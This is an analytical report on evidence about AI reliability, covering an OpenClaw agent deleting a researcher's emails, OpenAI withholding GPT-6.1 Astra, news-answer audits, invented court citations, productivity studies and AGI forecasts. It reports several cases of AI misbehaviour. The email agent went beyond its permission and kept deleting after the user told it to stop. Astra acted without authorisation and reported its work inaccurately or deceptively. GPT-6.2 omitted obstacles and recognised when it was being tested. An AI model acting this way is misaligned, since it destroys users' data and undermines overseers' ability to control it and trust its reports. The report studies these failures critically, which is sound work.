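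Yue messaged the agent from her phone to tell it to stop, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it. The deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed its processes. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the exchange afterwards, in which the agent admitted violating her rule and promised that it wouldn't happen again, much as ChatGPT had promised users about its use of dashes.

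An OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Yue, a Meta AI security researcher, without permission after working well on a test inbox for weeks (The Daily Star, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). Yue believes her real inbox was so much larger that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long text with a summary (Slashdot, *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*). If the summary leaves out a rule, that rule no longer affects the model's output.

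This plausibly explains why the agent started deleting, but it remains Yue's own diagnosis. It is less convincing about why the agent carried on, since her messages from the phone were recent and a summary of older text shouldn't have removed them. The harness may not have passed them to the model while it was busy, or the model may have received them and continued anyway, and these problems would need different fixes.

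Her weeks of testing were reasonable, but they showed only how the agent handled the test inbox. Even under identical conditions, 300 emails handled without a mistake would not rule out an error rate of 1%, because an agent with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. The conditions also differed, and if compaction was the cause, no amount of testing on an inbox too small to trigger it would have revealed the problem.

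A developer could exclude standing rules from the text that gets summarised and insert them again at every step. The rules would then stay in the model's context, but the model could still break them. It would be more reliable to let the agent read and label messages but have the email program require the user's approval before deleting any. Yue would also have needed a stop button that worked regardless of what the model did.

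IBTimes UK describes replies in which some people argued that if this could happen to a senior safety specialist, less technical users were at greater risk. They may be right that expertise doesn't protect against an instruction disappearing from the text. But her job also explains why so many people heard about the case. Fortune (2026) called her the most talked about person at Meta for one day in February. If an accountant had lost 200 emails in the same way, few people would probably have heard about it.

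Organisations have begun collecting such cases systematically. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an entry in its monitor of AI incidents. Engineers designing email assistants can learn from such a collection which kinds of failure recur and which safeguards were missing. However, it doesn't record the inboxes that agents sorted without trouble, so nobody can use it to estimate the risk of giving an agent access to an inbox.

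### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it reported its work to the user (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

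The instruction here was whatever limit a test task had set, and OpenAI's statement gives no example. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

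Agents' bad reporting makes their overstepping more serious. A user who learns that an agent has changed a file it should have left alone can usually restore the file. If the agent's report omits the change, the user has to compare the files to find it, and most people hand over a job to avoid that kind of work.

Jain attributed the problem to a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the company's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models. An agent should look for the new address if a web page has moved, but it should stop and ask if it is denied access to a colleague's folder. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages the agent to get around both obstacles.

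Suppose an agent meets 900 harmless obstacles and 100 real limits, again with invented numbers.

| Agent | Continues past harmless obstacles | Continues past real limits | Harmless obstacles overcome | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 2% | 450 | 2 |
| Persistent | 95% | 40% | 855 | 40 |
| Discerning | 95% | 2% | 855 | 2 |

A developer who can only make an agent more or less persistent has to choose between the first two rows. To match the third row, an agent must be able to tell a limit from an inconvenience. Li and colleagues' selectivity measure would also suit this problem. Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives the agents in the table selectivities of 0.48, 0.55 and 0.93. Jain's trade-off therefore holds for a model with a given ability to tell limits from inconveniences, but improving that ability would ease it.

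OpenAI hasn't given a rate at which GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped to go with Jain's statement, so outsiders can't compare it with other models. Developers also test for rare and dangerous behaviour by creating situations that invite it, so a model that oversteps often in those tests could do so rarely in ordinary office work. Still, OpenAI held the model back despite having commercial reasons to release it, which suggests the failures weren't trivial.

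OpenAI's immediate remedy was to withhold the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it wrote that it had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also described using sandboxes and monitoring so that if one layer of protection fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. Replit's separated databases follow much the same approach. OpenAI's measures also responded to a wider problem. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) and CBS News.

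### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the previous update. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. This claim is about the finished files, and an agent could follow a template perfectly after opening other files without permission.

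The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. According to its summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agents' work. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done.

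The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rather than with the model that OpenAI held back. At its launch, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In simulations, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. The two findings can both be true, because a model can respect limits more often in ordinary work but less often in cybersecurity tasks. Even so, "similar to GPT-6 Astra" only claims a return to an earlier standard that was itself in dispute. The released model is also worse than GPT-6 Astra in one respect on reporting, which was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1's release.

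Even the claim of similarity may be a little generous, because the system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results overstate how well it behaves in use, and the overstatement grows as the model gets better at recognising tests. thezvi goes further and reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That is possible, but establishing it would require knowing how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which signs of recognition alone don't show.

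OpenAI's advice to developers relies partly on the kind of instruction that failed Yue. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the company suggests a prompt that tells the model to keep working under reasonable, reversible assumptions, but to check with the user before any irreversible or destructive action. This rule is sensible and more precise than "confirm before acting", because it leaves the agent free to do harmless things. But it is still an instruction in a prompt and can fail as Yue's did, so a developer whose agent can delete customers' records would do well to have the software require confirmation too.

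Early accounts from users are mixed. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that feedback was mostly negative and that "mission creep", in which the model takes on more than the user asked for, was common. Altman conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* describes a reviewer's better experience. He asked for five dinners within a budget, with no dairy or seafood, and said halfway through that Wednesday's had to be portable and eaten cold. ChatGPT changed that meal and kept the rest of the plan.

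TechRadar also reports OpenAI's own figures, which cover a set of prompts rather than a single meal plan. GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1% of the prompts, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6, which reduced failures by about two fifths. OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts, so the typical user should see failures on far fewer than one in five. The figures also concern instructions about an answer's content, whereas GPT-6.1's trouble was with the limits on its actions.

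### Auditing answers about the news

Auditors can avoid selecting only striking cases by choosing their questions before they see the answers. The largest audit of this kind for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, and gave enough context.

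| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

The second row covers missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and the third includes invented details and outdated information. Together they exceed the total, so at least 6% of the answers had both kinds of problem. An answer could be entirely true and still count toward the 45% because it credited a claim to the wrong broadcaster, though the figure is often repeated as if nearly half of the answers were false. The 20% figure is more relevant for a reader who mainly wants to know whether to believe the answer.

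The rate is still high. If errors occurred independently, someone who asked five questions like those in the audit would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one answer with a major error.

The average also hides a large difference between products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers.

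With 3,000 answers, the margin of error on the 45% would be less than two percentage points if every answer were an independent draw from everything people ask about the news. But the broadcasters shared a core set of about 30 questions, and an assistant that is wrong about a subject in Dutch may well be wrong about it in Finnish. The 45% is therefore quite a precise estimate for the audit's own questions, but a much less precise one for news questions in general. Repeating the audit in many languages did show that the problems weren't peculiar to English or to one broadcaster's output, which a single-country study couldn't have shown.

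The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because they compete with the assistants for readers and object to how AI companies use their journalism. Their journalists also decided what counted as "significant", and a different panel might have been more lenient. But they were well placed to spot misused sources, particularly their own newsroom's reporting. The audit also has no human comparison, such as the error rate of ordinary news articles judged by the same criteria, so it doesn't show how much worse the assistants are than the alternative.

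AI companies often answer such criticism by saying that the prompts were unusual. When Google's AI summaries told people in 2024 to put glue on pizza, the company replied that such examples generally came from very uncommon queries. That is a good reply to a collection of screenshots but a weaker one to this audit, which asked about major news stories. It still applies in part, because the auditors asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible. Few people phrase questions that way, and the request gave the assistants an extra opportunity to misattribute something.

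Another common reply is that the audited version is out of date or isn't the company's best. Perplexity, for example, advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for its Deep Research mode. That figure came from a benchmark of short questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't contradict the audit, but a paid mode that researches for several minutes may well be more accurate than the free product. The auditors were right to test what most of the public used, since they were judging what the public was being told.

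The stronger objection to the audit now is its age. Its answers date from May and June 2025, before GPT-5, and OpenAI brought GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users in October 2026. An earlier BBC audit had found significant problems in 51% of answers, and the BBC's part of the later audit showed some improvement within months. The 45% figure therefore describes the assistants of mid-2025, and it would be unfair to quote it as the error rate of current ones. But the problem has not necessarily gone away. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, written after the switch to GPT-6, states that the chatbot still fabricates supporting evidence and forgets instructions in long conversations, although its evidence for the forgetting is one user's complaint and a study of older models.

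Repeating the audit on current products, with the same questions and criteria, would show how much has changed. The repeat would also need to add new news stories, because a model trained on last year's coverage is more likely to answer last year's questions correctly.

### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI system had invented, usually citations of judgments that don't exist. He includes a case when the court has found or implied that this happened. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that he had catalogued at least 490 filings, and the database has grown since.

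In the best-known case, from 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York submitted a brief citing several precedents that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and its answer was yes. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000. Language models are prone to making up legal citations because these are isolated facts, like strangers' birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts.

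Each entry has unusually good evidence behind it, because a judge or the opposing side looked for the precedent and couldn't find it. The database therefore proves that invented citations reach courts in many countries and that people suffer for it. It doesn't show how often AI systems invent citations. For a case to appear, somebody must use AI to draft a filing, the AI must invent a citation, the person must fail to notice, the court must catch it and mention it in a decision, and Charlotin must hear of it. So, roughly,

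number of entries = AI-drafted filings × share with an invention that survives checking × share that the court catches and Charlotin records

and the first and last of these can change a great deal while the AI stays the same.

The number of entries in the database can grow while the error rate falls. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people file 100,000 AI-drafted documents in one year, 2% contain an invented citation, and a tenth of those end up in the database, making 200 entries. Some years later people file a million such documents, only 0.4% contain an invented citation, and judges are so alert that a quarter of those end up in the database, making 1,000 entries. The count could also fall while the error rate rose, if courts became so used to invented citations that they stopped mentioning them.

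The entries also reflect people's failure to check citations. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a judgment exists, and few other kinds of office work have a quick and fairly strict test. Checking whether a real judgment supports the argument takes longer. Many of the people in these cases had no lawyer and may not have known how to check, but the professionals did not have that excuse. A tool that invented one citation in 1,000 could lead to more of these cases than one that invented one in 20, if its users trusted it so much that they stopped checking.

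Vendors' figures only partly fill this gap. In November, OpenAI said that Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its own legal search index, produced 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of 120 legal assignments, as Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports. The comparison has a denominator, but a percentage reduction doesn't give the remaining rate, which would affect how a law firm checks its filings. If Claude Opus 5.5 averaged two material hallucinations per assignment, Astra for Law would average one in every ten assignments; if it averaged 0.2, Astra for Law would average one in every hundred.

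## Field studies and surveys of users, firms and researchers

A law firm can avoid fines for invented citations by checking every one, but checking an unreliable tool's output takes staff time, which incident databases don't record. Researchers can estimate the effect of this extra work by following people who use AI at work and measuring how much more they finish. Most of the detailed evidence is about software, because programming tools log nearly everything their users do.

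### What checking costs

Suppose a job takes h minutes by hand. With AI, it takes c minutes to write the request and check the result, which is usable with probability p. If the worker redoes every failed job by hand, the average time per job is

c + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h whenever p is greater than c/h. For a one-hour job that takes 15 minutes to request and check, the results are:

| AI's success rate | Average time per job | Speed compared with working by hand |
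|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | the same |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 15.6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 15 minutes | 4 times |

A tool that fails at one job in five can thus more than double a worker's speed if someone catches the failures. But even a perfect tool can't make her more than four times as fast if she still checks all its work.

To go faster, a user has to check less, and that requires much higher reliability. Suppose the system succeeds with probability p, review takes c minutes, and a fault discovered later takes L minutes more to deal with than one caught in review. Skipping the review saves time on average only when (1 − p) × L is less than c. For a 15-minute review, L must be under 75 minutes at an 80% success rate and under 25 hours at 99%.

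### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

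Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 46% increase. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

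The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes either. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the study describes as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. However, AI-written pull requests merged about as often as others by the same author in the same month.

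Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

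The steady rate of reversals could mean that much of this code didn't need human review, or that nobody has noticed the faults yet, because a developer has to find a bad change before undoing it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the data don't show whether the bugs were in old code or new AI-written code. The researchers conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and they warn that the company is close to a best case because it paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects. In code repositories from before 2022, the estimated gain in output from adopting AI was about 12%, which could be due to chance, compared with 44% in newer ones.

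The shift away from human review is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

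### From writing code to releasing software

A merged pull request is still several steps away from a product that people use. In the May 2026 working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

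| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits, and releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a weak-link model, in which people have to do something at each stage before the work can move on. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. A simplified version for one stage is

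output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the work arriving from the AI-assisted stage and H is the human effort available to deal with it. Both start at 1, and the equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity. If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by 26%. Several such stages in a row could turn an enormous increase in code into a modest increase in releases.

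This doesn't show that unreliable code holds releases back. People would still have to decide what to build and when to publish it even if the AI never made a mistake. A release may also contain more than it used to. The comparison with the previous year could reflect other changes in how people use GitHub, although tests with non-AI tools gave the researchers some reassurance. They couldn't measure software quality directly or see most software that companies write for internal use.

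The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among tasks agents completed successfully for the company's researchers, over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Such figures from real work are rare, and this one covers roughly the six months before the post appeared in September.

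OpenAI's figure leaves out failed tasks, so the share of all such tasks that agents complete alone must be lower still. If agents succeeded at 80% of them, they would complete fewer than 40% without help. Benchmarks such as METR's give agents no such help, so in that respect OpenAI's measure of success is easier to meet.

An agent that needs intervention can still be useful, for example if a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it and it saves her six hours. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took, or how many corrected a mistake rather than changed the plan. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded uncertain cases. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and presumably avoided some they expected to go badly.

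The interventions matter more as people run more agents. A researcher can watch one agent, but if she runs four, several may need her help at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

### What users report

Surveys reach people who work outside software, but they measure what people notice and remember. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. Among other questions, it asked whether AI might develop in ways that went against their hopes for it or their values. Another Claude-based system sorted the answers.

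Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so these figures don't show what worried them most. Concern about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall. The question also asked how AI might develop, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how well it works today.

A second analysis covered everything people said in the interviews and is more informative about their experience. In total, 37% said that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had seen this first-hand. A smaller share, 22%, said that AI improved their decisions. Half the users mentioned saving time as a benefit, while 18% worried that the gain was illusory, for instance because of the time spent checking. One American called the effort of verifying everything a permanent "fact-check tax".

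Nearly half the lawyers had encountered unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. Both results would be expected if lawyers use AI heavily and catch many of its mistakes. The sample can't show how common either experience is among the public, because everyone in it was an active user who volunteered for an interview. People who had given up on AI because it kept making mistakes were unlikely to take part.

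### What firms report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

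Effects on profits have been slower to appear. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, compared with 39% in the previous edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). With samples of this size, a two-point fall could easily be chance. The share attributing at least 5% of earnings to AI stayed at about 6%.

Meanwhile, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. They may be right, but people are poor judges of this. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well, but believed it had made them faster. Dubach writes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that METR's later estimates couldn't reliably establish how large the gains are now. That slowdown therefore shouldn't count against current tools, but the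 developers' mistaken belief is a good reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much time they save.

Personal gains could also be real without raising profits. Reviewing AI output may use up the time saved, customers may benefit through lower prices, or the firm may spend the savings on more AI. About one respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The survey doesn't show how much unreliability contributes. Its respondents also answered as individuals, and a junior employee may know little about how AI has affected the company's earnings.

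Better models have since replaced the ones covered by all these results. The users spoke to Anthropic in December 2025, the data from the company with the doubling target end in April 2026, and McKinsey's survey closed three months before GPT-6 Astra came out. Researchers tried to measure whether new models had raised output at the company, but an invented release date in August 2025 showed as large an effect as the real release dates. They couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of developers using AI more.

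### When researchers expect AGI

Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on what they are asked. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, TechSpot reports. Of the 475 respondents, 67% came from universities, according to The Decoder, and just over half were in North America.

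The survey question was about method, so someone who expects a new method to produce AGI within five years could answer "very unlikely". People still often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. The survey also predates most of the agents that the later studies tested, and it is unclear how much of the progress since then counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive. It surveyed a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions, from 20 April to 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost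 of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' forecasts imply even odds of AGI some years after 2050.

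The definition makes the forecast date later because it covers every occupation. If AI surpassed the best accountants, translators and programmers in 2030 but not the best judges until 2050, AGI would arrive in 2050. The same experts gave a much earlier median date, 2030, for the narrower achievement of an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028. Brockman could say in 2026 that AGI had arrived partly because he didn't have to meet a standard like the institute's.

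Other definitions of AGI are strict in some respects and lax in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that the definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics, where progress is lagging, but requires neither long stretches of independent work nor original scientific insight. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The review also suggests that Metaculus attracts forecasters unusually interested in AI, which could make their dates earlier than those of a broader group.

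The institute's panel has probably been too cautious about near-term progress. The institute asked the experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours at the time, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Nearly all the growth the experts expected by December had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey's opening. METR's estimate is uncertain, and this is only one benchmark, so it can't show how far off the panel is in general.

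The well-known forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. The institute's experts may well move their 2050 date earlier too. But faster progress on software tasks would have a limited effect on that date, because their definition of AGI requires AI to master every occupation.
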